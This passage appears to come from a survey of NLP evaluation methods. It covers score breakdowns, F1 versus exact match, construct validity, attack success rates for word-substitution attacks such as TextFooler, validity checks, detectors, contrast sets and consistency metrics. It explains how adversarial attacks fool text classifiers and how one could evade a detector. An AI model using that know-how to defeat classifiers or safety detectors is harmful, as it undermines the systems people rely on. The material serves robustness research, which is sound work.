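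Finer groups also contain fewer items. Gupta and colleagues report 92.86% on double negation for one model, which is the score that 26 right answers out of 28 would give. In a group of that size, a single item changes the score by 3.6 points. Mille and colleagues warn that such slices may be too small to give meaningful results. They split one dataset of table descriptions by table size, which had 693 values. Unless a test set is very large, most of 693 groups will have only a few items.

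Mille and colleagues also point out that splitting a test set can only tell us about the examples in it. HANS has no comparatives, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", so no breakdown of HANS could show how a model handles them. When McCoy and colleagues tried BERT on another group's test of comparatives, it got 100% of the entailment pairs right but only 26% to 28% of the others.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

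F1 in question answering counts shared words, so it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the gold answer is "University of Southern California", the wrong answer "University of Southern Mississippi" has three of its four words in common with it, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The correct answer "USC" gets 0 unless the people who built the test listed it as an alternative.

An adversarial test can make this worse, because its wrong answers may resemble the right ones. In Jia and Liang's Super Bowl question, "Jeff Dean" and "John Elway" share no words, so the fooled model's F1 fell from 1 to 0. If the distracting sentence had been about a "Jack Elway", the model would have been equally wrong, but its F1 would have fallen only to 0.5.

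Breaking F1 down by question type doesn't solve this, since each group's average can still include credit for wrong answers. The evaluator has to score individual answers differently. One option is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer is identical to the gold answer, usually after minor clean-up such as ignoring capital letters. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Only 20.9% used a score with partial credit, and hardly any used that alone. Exact match correctly gives 0 to the wrong answer "University of Southern Mississippi", but it also gives 0 to "quarterback John Elway", which is correct but not identical to the gold answer.

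Reporting both metrics helps somewhat. Take two invented systems that each answer 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers identical to the gold answer | 70 | 50 |
| Answers with an F1 of 0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Answers with no word in common | 30 | 10 |
| Average F1 | 70 | 70 |
| Exact match | 70 | 50 |

The 20-point gap between B's two scores is credit for partial matches. Those forty answers could be correct with a few extra words, which would make B the better system, or they could be forty wrong names. Someone has to read them to find out. BLEU has a similar weakness in translation, where one wrong word can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely lower the score.

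### The causes of a low score

Splitting the score and checking every answer can show where a model fails without showing why. The model may lack the ability being tested, or its training data may have given it no reason to use that ability. The gold labels may be wrong, or the test format may be unfamiliar to the model. These causes call for different responses, and the test was meant to find only the first two.

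HANS shows how hard it is to separate the first two. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects might mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But earlier research had found that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mostly to MNLI, and BERT reached 100% on every part of HANS after they added 30,000 similar examples to its training data. Architecture probably played some part too, because SPINN learned from the same data as DA and ESIM and did better on two of the three heuristics. This evidence came from comparing models, retraining them or consulting other research, and BERT's score alone could not have separated the two explanations.

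Even a finer breakdown can leave the cause of a low score unclear. BERT did worse on subsequence pairs than on constituent pairs, even though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence sentences they chose may be harder, or that BERT may have learned the subsequence heuristic along with some exceptions to it.

Careful test design can rule out some causes of error in advance. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might miss this only because it has never seen "believed" followed by a clause. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction they needed. They also chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student"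 for being absurd.

When a hard test consists of altered items, comparing each one with its original further narrows down the possible causes of a low score. Mille and colleagues treat the alteration as an intervention and measure its causal effect. This can show that a typo or a reordering lowered the score, but not whether the model lacks an ability or has just seen too few such alterations.

Wrong gold labels can lower a score when nothing is the matter with the model. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the items in a two-label test, but 10% of the gold labels are wrong, at random. It gets credit when both it and the label are right, and when both are wrong:

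$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=0.86.$$

The nine missing points would look like a weakness in the model. Label errors are unlikely to explain the HANS results, because three linguists who had not heard of the project agreed with the gold labels 97% of the time. Crowdworkers scored 76%, well below the 92% that another study found for MNLI, so the sentences are harder for people too. The crowdworkers' errors were spread evenly over the two labels, so McCoy and colleagues think they were unlikely to be using the heuristics.

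Format is a common problem with current language models. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks ask, at least in part, for structured responses such as JSON, a notation for data that programs can read. A model that writes valid JSON 70% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases scores 63%, the same as a model that always writes valid JSON but is right 63% of the time. To tell the two apart, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format skill separately and letting models retry. They recommend something similar for factual knowledge that a test requires but isn't meant to measure.

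In psychological testing, the underlying issue is called construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about the thing it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with a model's capabilities. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity. The standard was lenient, since a paper could meet it by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. The figure is also approximate, because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review covers papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

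Bean and colleagues recommend analysing a model's errors to see whether they correlate with something other than the target ability. They apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that researchers use to test reasoning. Its creators attribute the difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. The creators gave their model a calculator, but other researchers may not, and their scores would then differ because of the set-up. Bean and colleagues would have the model answer with a mathematical expression and let the scoring program calculate the result, so that a multiplication error doesn't count as a reasoning failure.

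## Attack success rate and whether the altered inputs are valid

An attack on a classifier is usually a program that keeps altering an input until the classifier's answer changes or the program runs out of options. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks mainly by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. A typical word-level attack finds the words that most affect the classifier's answer and replaces them with similar ones.

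### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 720 of those 900. The attack success rate (ASR) is 720/900, or 80%. The other 180 labels stay correct, so accuracy under attack is 180/1,000, or 18%.

The two measures are closely related. If the classifier gets *C* of *N* inputs right and the attack flips *F* of those answers, then

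$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{F}{C},\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=\frac{C-F}{N}=\frac{C}{N}\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}).$$

Accuracy under attack is therefore the ordinary accuracy times (1 − ASR), here 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. This assumes that the attack skips the 100 reviews that the classifier already got wrong. If the attack altered those too, and the classifier then got ten of them right, accuracy under attack would be 19%.

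Under the same assumption, ASR equals the relative drop in accuracy, which is also (90 − 18)/90 = 80%. It can therefore mislead in the same way when models have different accuracies before the attack. If a weaker classifier gets 600 reviews right and the attack succeeds on 420 of them, its ASR is lower, at 70%, but its accuracy under attack is the same 18%.

Researchers use different denominators for attack success rate (ASR). *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides the number of misclassified altered texts by the number of all altered texts. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 reviews before an attack. If the attack alters all 1,000, those 100 stay misclassified and 720 more become misclassified, ASR by this definition is 82%. For chat models, ASR usually means the share of attack goals that a judge considers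 achieved. Attacks on translation systems need their own definition of success because a sentence has many acceptable translations.

### Queries, words changed and similarity

Attack success rate does not measure how much work an attack took or how much of the original text is left. Researchers therefore often also report the average number of queries (how many times the attack ran the model on a candidate text), the share of words or characters changed, and the similarity between the altered text and the original.

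*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) compared the search methods of two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. TextFooler changes one word at a time and keeps the most damaging replacement, while GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates many candidate texts. With the same rules about which replacements were allowed, TextFooler's search fooled BERT on 91.1% of short film-review excerpts and needed 77 queries per excerpt. The genetic search fooled it on 95.0% but needed 3,226 queries per excerpt. The gain of 4 points might be worth 42 times as many queries to a researcher who owns the model, but probably not to an outsider who can send only a few hundred.

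To measure how similar the altered text is to the original, evaluators can use BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, or compare sentence embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Evaluators usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) computed BLEU only for successful attacks, since a failed attack may leave the text unchanged and so raise the average.

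A small change to an input can still alter the right answer. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful". Only one word is different, but the review is now negative, so a classifier should change its answer. The usual formula for ASR would count the changed answer as a successful attack.

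### When an altered input is valid

Xu and colleagues give four criteria for a good adversarial example in text:

- It fools the classifier.
- It is similar to the original.
- It reads fluently.
- It keeps its original label.

Xu and colleagues measure the first three criteria automatically but argue that only people can decide whether the label is the same. For fluency, they used sentence probabilities from a language model, because what they describe as word salad scored highly on a version of BERT that other researchers had trained to recognise acceptable sentences.

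Suppose people read the 720 flipped reviews from the example above and find that the edits changed the correct answer for 288 of them. That leaves 432 valid flips. If the system also has a detector that screens incoming texts for attacks, and it catches half of the valid flips, 216 get through.

| What counts as a success | Flips | Share of the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any flip | 720 | 80% |
| A flip that leaves the true answer unchanged | 432 | 48% |
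| A valid flip that the detector misses | 216 | 24% |

The valid ASR of 48% counts an invalid flip as a failed attack. Excluding the 288 invalid cases from the denominator as well would give 432/612, or 71%, which is the success rate among the remaining inputs. Because these two rates measure different things, a paper that reports a valid ASR should state the denominator.

The 48% may also underestimate how often the attack could find a valid text that fools the classifier. Most attacks stop at the first text that fools it, and if that text is invalid, a longer search might have found a valid one. To measure this, an evaluator has to check validity during the search, which is expensive if people do the checking.

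### Checks with human readers

Several groups have asked people to read the altered texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They chose the expected label for 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. Since they did not always choose the expected label for the originals either, only about 17 points of the shortfall can be attributed to the alterations. For four of the nine attacks, readers did about as well as on the originals, but for each of the other five, they labelled over 25% of the texts wrongly.

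*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* separates the alterations that fooled the classifier from those that didn't:

| Who altered the text | Sentiment unchanged when the attack failed | Sentiment unchanged when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic algorithm | 98% | 86% |
| People | 90% | 58% |

In both cases, successful alterations were less likely to be valid. This is expected because reversing a text's real sentiment is an easy way to change a good classifier's answer. An evaluator should therefore check validity on the successful attacks, since a sample of all altered texts will overstate how many of them are valid.

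Some checks have had more encouraging results. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that readers were only 2% less accurate on IMDB film reviews altered by its attack than on the originals. The check covered 100 altered reviews, so the real difference could easily be several points larger or smaller. IMDB reviews are also long, so readers may still have plenty of evidence of what the reviewer thought after a few words are replaced.

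*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports the lowest figures. Its annotators judged valid only 25.5% of texts from an attack that picks replacements to fit the context, 20.0% from one that uses synonyms and 31.5% from one that adds typos. The paper cites similar findings from earlier work, including the paper on AdvGLUE, a benchmark made of adversarial examples. Its figures are lower than the others partly because it counts a text as invalid if the meaning has changed, even if the label hasn't. One of its invalid examples is a film review that is full of misspellings but still recognisably positive. A validity rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the annotators were asked.

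### Stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues wanted to know how much of a high ASR would remain if an attack had to produce better texts. They first asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Earlier studies had often asked only whether the two texts were similar, and a reader may well say yes when they differ by a few words. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one text, TextFooler changed a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

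They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. It required much greater similarity between each word and its replacement (a cosine of at least 0.9, where the original had required 0.5) and between the whole texts (at least 0.98), and it rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The two similarity thresholds came from experiments with human readers. BERT was the target throughout:

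| Dataset | Meaning rating, original → stricter | ASR, original → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film-review excerpts | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar.

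The lower figures do not measure the share of inputs for which a valid attack exists, because the filter rejects texts by a similarity score and presumably discards some valid texts along with the bad ones. The figures also depend heavily on the threshold for word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed that requirement but kept the other two, ASR rose again to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing the grammar check changed it by less than 2 points. They also note that some attackers don't need such strict rules, and that their results don't show how well BERT would handle careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

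The same experiments show why published success rates are hard to compare. When both searches had to follow the same rules, GeneticAttack's had a slightly higher ASR than TextFooler's, 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones. TextFooler's reported ASR had been higher, which suggested that its search was better, but TextFooler also allowed less similar replacements.

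Xu and colleagues adjusted six attacks until each lowered a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, then compared the quality of the texts. For Yelp reviews, the levels were about 90%, 80% and 70%, starting from classifiers with 94% to 98% accuracy. The texts generally became less fluent and less like the originals as the attacks got stronger. Human readers then judged 50 texts for each of the three best attacks at the 90% and 70% levels. Xu and colleagues conclude that all the methods give up some of the original sentiment to fool the classifier, and so in a way "cheat". But the samples were small and the pattern was uneven. For two of the attacks, the texts kept their sentiment more often at the stronger 70% setting.

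Even the strongest of these settings, which reduces accuracy from 97% to 70%, has an ASR of about 28%, far below the 85% to 95% that TextFooler reached under its own rules. Xu and colleagues (2021) explain that they chose low success rates so that annotators could make sense of the texts. Their ratings may therefore overstate the quality of texts produced by attacks at full strength.

That paper also shows that an overall success rate can hide one-sided errors, just as overall accuracy did on HANS. An early version of its attack reduced a classifier's accuracy to 66.0%. The classifier still got 99.8% of positive reviews right but only 28.4% of negative ones, so nearly all of the attack's successes were on negative reviews.

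### A label check and a detector

In the study of robustness tests described earlier, Gupta and colleagues build both of the corrections from the worked example into the definition of ASR. Let *C* be the set of inputs that the model originally gets right, *x′* the altered version of an input *x*, *f*(*x′*) the model's answer to it and *d*(*x′*) the detector's verdict. If *y*(*x*) and *y*(*x′*) are the true labels before and after the alteration, the revised measure is

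$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{revised}}=\frac{\#\{x\in C:\ f(x')\neq y(x),\ \ y(x')=y(x),\ \ d(x')=\text{real}\}}{\#C}.$$

An attack succeeds only if it meets all three conditions on the same input. The usual ASR has only the first condition.

They report three further rates to show why the revised figure is lower:

- The label-altering rate is the share of inputs in *C* whose true label the attack changes.
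- The defence success rate measures how often the detector catches well-formed attacks.
- The false-alarm rate, which they call the defence failure rate, is the share of genuine inputs that the detector flags as attacks.

The false-alarm rate is essential because a detector that flagged every input would reduce ASR to zero but make the system useless. Gupta and colleagues therefore count the attacker as successful if either the revised ASR or the false-alarm rate is high.

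The study tested five attacks on 19 fine-tuned models, using MNLI for inference and AGNews for sorting news articles by topic. GPT-4 supplied the true labels of the altered texts. The detector was a BERT model trained on ordinary texts and on texts altered by TextFooler. The most striking result was for TextFooler against GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters) on MNLI, where ASR was 94.9% by the usual definition and 6% by the revised one.

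Changed labels were a large part of the problem on MNLI. For three of the five attacks, the label-altering rate averaged 40% across the models, and for a fourth, BAE, it was higher. The exception was DeepWordBug, which edits characters instead of replacing words. The rates were lower on AGNews, between 11% and 32%, perhaps because changing one word is less likely to alter the topic of an article than the logical relation between two sentences.

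The false-alarm rates were 6.61% on MNLI and 0.83% on AGNews. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the system still works, but whether 6.61% is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are attacks, a 6.61% false-alarm rate produces about 6,600 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every attack.

The 6% is not a reliable general estimate, because Gupta and colleagues measured ASR on only 100 examples per task, so the figure rests on about six texts. They had also trained the detector on TextFooler, the attack it was facing. DeepWordBug is a fairer test because it was new to the detector, and its ASR still fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 on AGNews. On MNLI, the detector caught between 40% and 84% of the examples from attacks it hadn't seen in training, except for BAE's, which it often missed. But none of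 the five attacks targeted the detector. An attacker who knew about it could keep searching for a text that fooled both the model and the detector, so these results probably overstate how well the defence works.

The labels from GPT-4 were another source of error. Gupta and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% of them were wrong. One of the researchers checked 100 altered texts from each of two attacks on each task. On AGNews, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels at least 95% of the time, but on MNLI it agreed only 80.0% of the time for TextFooler and 84.3% for DeepWordBug. These percentages exclude texts the researcher considered invalid because they were incomprehensible or fell between two labels. Invalid texts made up 35% of the TextFooler sample on MNLI, and GPT-4 had to label those as well.

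Such errors can make valid attacks look invalid. If all 720 flips in the worked example were valid but the labeller wrongly marked 20% of them as changed, ASR would appear to fall from 80% to 64%. But such errors can't explain the whole result. If GPT-4 gave a wrong label at random 20% of the time, choosing equally between the other two MNLI labels, a measured label-altering rate of 40% would correspond to a true rate of about 29%. With a 10% error rate, the true rate would be about 35%.

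### Potency and resilience

An attack may produce thousands of altered texts, and checking them all takes a lot of work. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) check a sample to estimate what share of an attack's texts is correct, then multiply the scores by that share. They worked with FEVER, a task in which a system decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information. The system must also return the right evidence sentences, unless the answer is "not enough information".

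An altered claim counts as correct if it is grammatical, has the right label and follows the rules of the task. The attack may change the label, as long as it supplies the new one. For example, adding "not" to the false claim that Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni (he produced it) makes the claim true, so the attack relabels it as supported. The usual ASR cannot account for such changes, because it always scores the altered text against the original label.

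If *c*ₐ is the share of attack *a*'s claims that are correct, and *f*ₛₐ is the score of system *s* on that attack's claims (from 0 to 1), then

$$\text{potency}(a)=c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}(1-f_{sa}),\qquad \text{resilience}(s)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A} c_a f_{sa}}{\sum_{a\in A} c_a},$$

where *S* is the set of systems and *A* the set of attacks. Potency is the average error that an attack causes, reduced in proportion to its incorrect claims. Resilience is a system's average score over the attacks, with more weight on the attacks whose claims are more often correct.

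Thorne and colleagues tested six systems on claims from three kinds of attack. The first used 61 hand-written rules. The second used three versions of SEARs, a published method that looks for rewriting rules that keep the meaning but change a model's answer. The third replaced words using WordNet, then translated the sentence into another language and back. The team estimated each correctness rate from about 100 claims.

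| Source of the claims | Average error | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unaltered test claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs (best of three versions) | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| WordNet and translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The WordNet attack caused the most errors but had the lowest potency, because two thirds of its claims were incorrect. Even unaltered claims had a higher potency than any automatic attack. This shows that potency includes the mistakes the systems would have made without an attack, so it isn't a success rate.

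Multiplying the two averages works only if systems make errors equally often on correct and incorrect claims. That is doubtful, since a system that gives the right answer to a mislabelled claim is marked wrong. For the WordNet attack, 66% of the claims were incorrect and the error rate was 65.64%. Every error could have fallen on an incorrect claim, in which case the attack produced no valid errors. The systems could also have failed on all the correct claims, in which case valid errors would make up 34% of the claims. For the hand-written rules, the range is much narrower, from about 53% to 63%. Potency is therefore most trustworthy when nearly all the altered texts are correct. The revised ASR of Gupta and colleagues avoids the problem by checking validity and error on the same text.

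The correctness weights had far less effect on the comparison of systems. The published resilience scores run from 22.28% to 58.66%. Unweighted averages over the five sets of altered claims differ from them by at most about 1.4 points and rank the systems in the same order. The weights would matter more if one system did badly mainly on the low-quality attacks.

The most resilient system was a transformer model that had come fourth in the original FEVER competition. Thorne and colleagues found that it mostly answered "not enough information" on the rule-based claims. FEVER's scoring requires no evidence for that answer, so the system scored higher by giving it when it couldn't find evidence, which explains some of its resilience.

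### Measuring the model instead of the attack

Chen and colleagues argue that ASR became the standard measure because researchers were competing to build stronger attacks and defences. Someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to use needs different information. A single ASR measures how the model performed against one attack, which the evaluator often chose by intuition, and an attack designer can raise the rate by allowing lower-quality texts.

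Their alternative starts from eight kinds of variation that a model should be able to handle, including typos, look-alike characters, synonyms, changes in sentence structure and irrelevant additions. They mark whether each kind is likely to come from ordinary users, attackers or both. For each kind, they generate at least 100 altered versions of a text and report two scores. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model gets every version right, while the average score is the share of versions that it gets right. If a model is right on 99 of 100 versions of every text, its worst-case score is 0% and its average score is 99%.

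The worst-case score matters more to someone facing a determined attacker, and the average score to someone whose users make typing mistakes. In tests of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, the average score held up well when typos were rare, but the worst-case score dropped sharply. With heavier changes, most attacks pushed the worst-case score close to zero for every model, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Attacks that used the model's confidence scores to pick important words did more damage on average than attacks that followed fixed rules, but less in the worst case. Chen and colleagues suggest that the confidence-based attacks did less in the worst case because they only tried changing certain words.

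To deal with invalid texts, they give less weight to heavily altered ones. They compute a score θ at each of *n* degrees of alteration, ordered from the heaviest to the lightest, and combine the scores step by step:

$$V_1=\theta_1,\qquad V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t .$$

Suppose a model scores 20 on heavily altered texts, 50 on moderately altered ones and 80 on lightly altered ones. The plain average is 50, while the combined score is 57.5 with β = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues use. A smaller β puts more emphasis on the lightly altered texts, although Chen and colleagues write that it emphasizes the heavily altered ones. The combined score is 72.8 with β = 0.2 and 36.8 with β = 0.8. Anyone who uses this score should also publish β and the separate scores.

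The weighting is based on the idea that lighter changes are more likely to be valid. Human annotators mostly confirmed this, and the degree of change predicted their judgements better than grammar errors, sentence similarity or how predictable the text was to a language model. Chen and colleagues also object to using a single similarity threshold for all attacks because it can exclude texts with harmless typos like those real users make. Their own method can let in invalid texts, because even a light change can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They describe it as an approximate solution, and people still need to read a sample of the altered texts.

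## Scoring related inputs together

Chen and colleagues' worst-case score gives credit for a text only if the model gets every altered version right. Scoring related inputs as a group is also useful when there is no attacker, and the alterations can change the correct answer, as they usually do in a contrast set.

### Contrast sets

Ordinary test sets often have the same gaps as the training data. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment pairs, so a model can score well by treating them as a sign that the answer is not entailment. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose filling in the gaps around individual test items:

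1. An expert, ideally one of the people who built the dataset, lists the phenomena that it should cover.
2. The expert takes items from the test set and makes small edits that target these phenomena and usually change the gold label.
3. The expert doesn't look at a model's answers while editing, because the edits could otherwise end up targeting the quirks of that model.

For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Parsing took longer, about 15 minutes per sentence.

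One of the parsing items is "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the "with" phrase modifies "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". A parser that relies only on the words "demanded talks with" will give the same analysis both times, so it must get one wrong. Other shortcuts also rely on features that a small edit leaves in place, so the model's answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

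Gardner and colleagues call this almost the opposite of an adversarial example, which changes the model's answer but not the correct one. Their main measure is contrast consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every item right, including the original:

$$\text{contrast consistency}=\frac{\#\{B:\ f(x)=y(x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } B\}}{\#\{B\}},$$

where *B* is a group of related items, *f*(*x*) the model's answer to item *x* and *y*(*x*) the gold label. They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. The group sizes below follow from their counts by arithmetic.

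| Dataset | Task | Items per group | Original test | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Stance towards a claim | 2 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Sentiment | 2 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 5.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Order of events | 2.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Reasoning with numbers | 2.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
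| NLVR2 | Statements about images | 3.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Quoref | Working out who or what a word refers to | 2.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 2 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| UD English | Parsing | 2 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 2 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores for the original and edited items use each dataset's own metric, such as accuracy or F1. Contrast consistency is lower than both in every row, as expected, because a model has more chances to fail in a group than on a single item. Consistency also depends on group size. A model that is right on 90% of items, with errors falling at random, will get 81% of pairs fully right but only 53% of groups of six. BoolQ's 59.0 is therefore not directly comparable with IMDb's 77.8.

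To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 originals and their edited versions for each of four datasets. Nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref, while the models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points respectively. Difficulty for people can therefore explain only part of the models' drop.

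Contrast sets are better at showing that a model lacks an ability than at showing that it has one. An expert writes only a few of the possible edits, and a model that handles those may still fail on others.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, without the image and parsing tasks, on Flan-T5-11B, a later model trained on the training data of all these datasets. Consistency was much higher than in 2020 on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but it was still low on every dataset except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, scores on the ordinary task improved more than consistency did. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. Two newer models from 2023, Llama-2 and Tülu-2, were less consistent on average than Flan-T5.

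### How accuracy limits consistency

More accurate models are usually more consistent. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) works out how much consistency can vary at a given accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs, or 200 items, and gets 150 items right. Each fully correct pair uses up two right answers, so there can be at most 75 such pairs. The model also has 50 wrong answers, each of which can spoil at most one pair, so at least 50 pairs must be fully correct. For *n* pairs and *a* right answers, the number *c* of fully correct pairs must satisfy

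$$\max(0,\,a-n)\ \le\ c\ \le\ \lfloor a/2\rfloor .$$

The model gets 75 pairs fully correct if its errors all come two to a pair, and 50 if every error falls in a different pair. If the errors fell at random, it would get about 56 pairs fully correct on average. The range narrows as accuracy rises. A model with 190 right answers must have between 90 and 95 fully correct pairs, so measuring its consistency adds little information beyond its accuracy.

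### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović then ask whether a model is more or less consistent than its accuracy would lead one to expect. They consider every possible way of distributing the model's *a* right answers over the 2*n* items. Relative consistency is the share of these arrangements in which the number of fully correct pairs is no higher than the model's own:

$$\mathrm{RC}(c,a)=\sum_{k=\max(0,\,a-n)}^{c}\frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{a-2k}\,2^{\,a-2k}}{\binom{2n}{a}} .$$

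The denominator is the number of possible arrangements, and the numerator is the number with exactly *k* fully correct pairs. To get the numerator, we choose the *k* pairs, then the pairs with one right answer, and then which item is right in each of those.

Their example compares two models on 100 pairs. The expected numbers of pairs follow from the same formula.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
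| Accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Contrast consistency | 45% | 55% |
| Fully correct pairs expected if errors fall at random | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0 | 37.1 |

Model 2 is better to deploy because it gets more items right and more pairs fully right. Model 1 has higher relative consistency because it gets slightly more pairs fully right than it would if its errors were random, while Model 2 gets slightly fewer. That difference could matter when comparing how well two training methods encourage consistent answers.

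Relative consistency can also separate models with similar consistency. Gardner and colleagues report a consistency of 17.3% for the parser and 17.6% for the ROPES model. Johnson and Marasović calculate a relative consistency of about 0 for the parser and 97.8 for the ROPES model. The parser was right on about 55% of items, so random errors would have left about 31% of its pairs fully correct. It did much worse because it almost always attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences, so getting one right usually meant getting the other wrong.

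The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, is not true in practice. Differences in difficulty can greatly change the score. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on items in 50 easy pairs and 55% of the time on items in 50 hard pairs. Its accuracy is 75%, and it will get both items right in about 60 pairs, for a relative consistency of about 99. If each of the 100 pairs instead has an easy original item and a hard edited one, accuracy is still 75%, but the model will get both items right in only about 52 pairs, for a relative consistency of about 2. In both cases the errors are random apart from the differences in difficulty.

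An evaluator can partly check whether harder edits explain low consistency by multiplying the accuracies on original and edited items. For the parser, 64.7% × 46.0% is about 30%, far above its consistency of 17.3%, so harder edits can't explain the result.

### The invariance rate

Contrast consistency rewards a model for changing its answer when the correct answer changes. The invariance rate covers the opposite situation. It is the share of meaning-preserving changes that leave the model's answer the same, whether that answer is right or wrong. (CheckList, a method for testing single abilities, includes invariance tests of this kind.)

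A sentiment classifier that labels every review "positive" has an invariance rate of 100%, because rewording a review never changes its label. On contrast pairs with one positive and one negative review, the same classifier has an accuracy of 50% and a contrast consistency of 0%.

Real models can come close to this. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rephrased questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models on them. One of the benchmarks was SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. They sorted each answer into one of three outcomes (correct, incorrect or not attempted) and counted the questions whose outcome varied with the wording:

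| Model | Accuracy on the original wording | Questions whose outcome varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4% | 5.0% |

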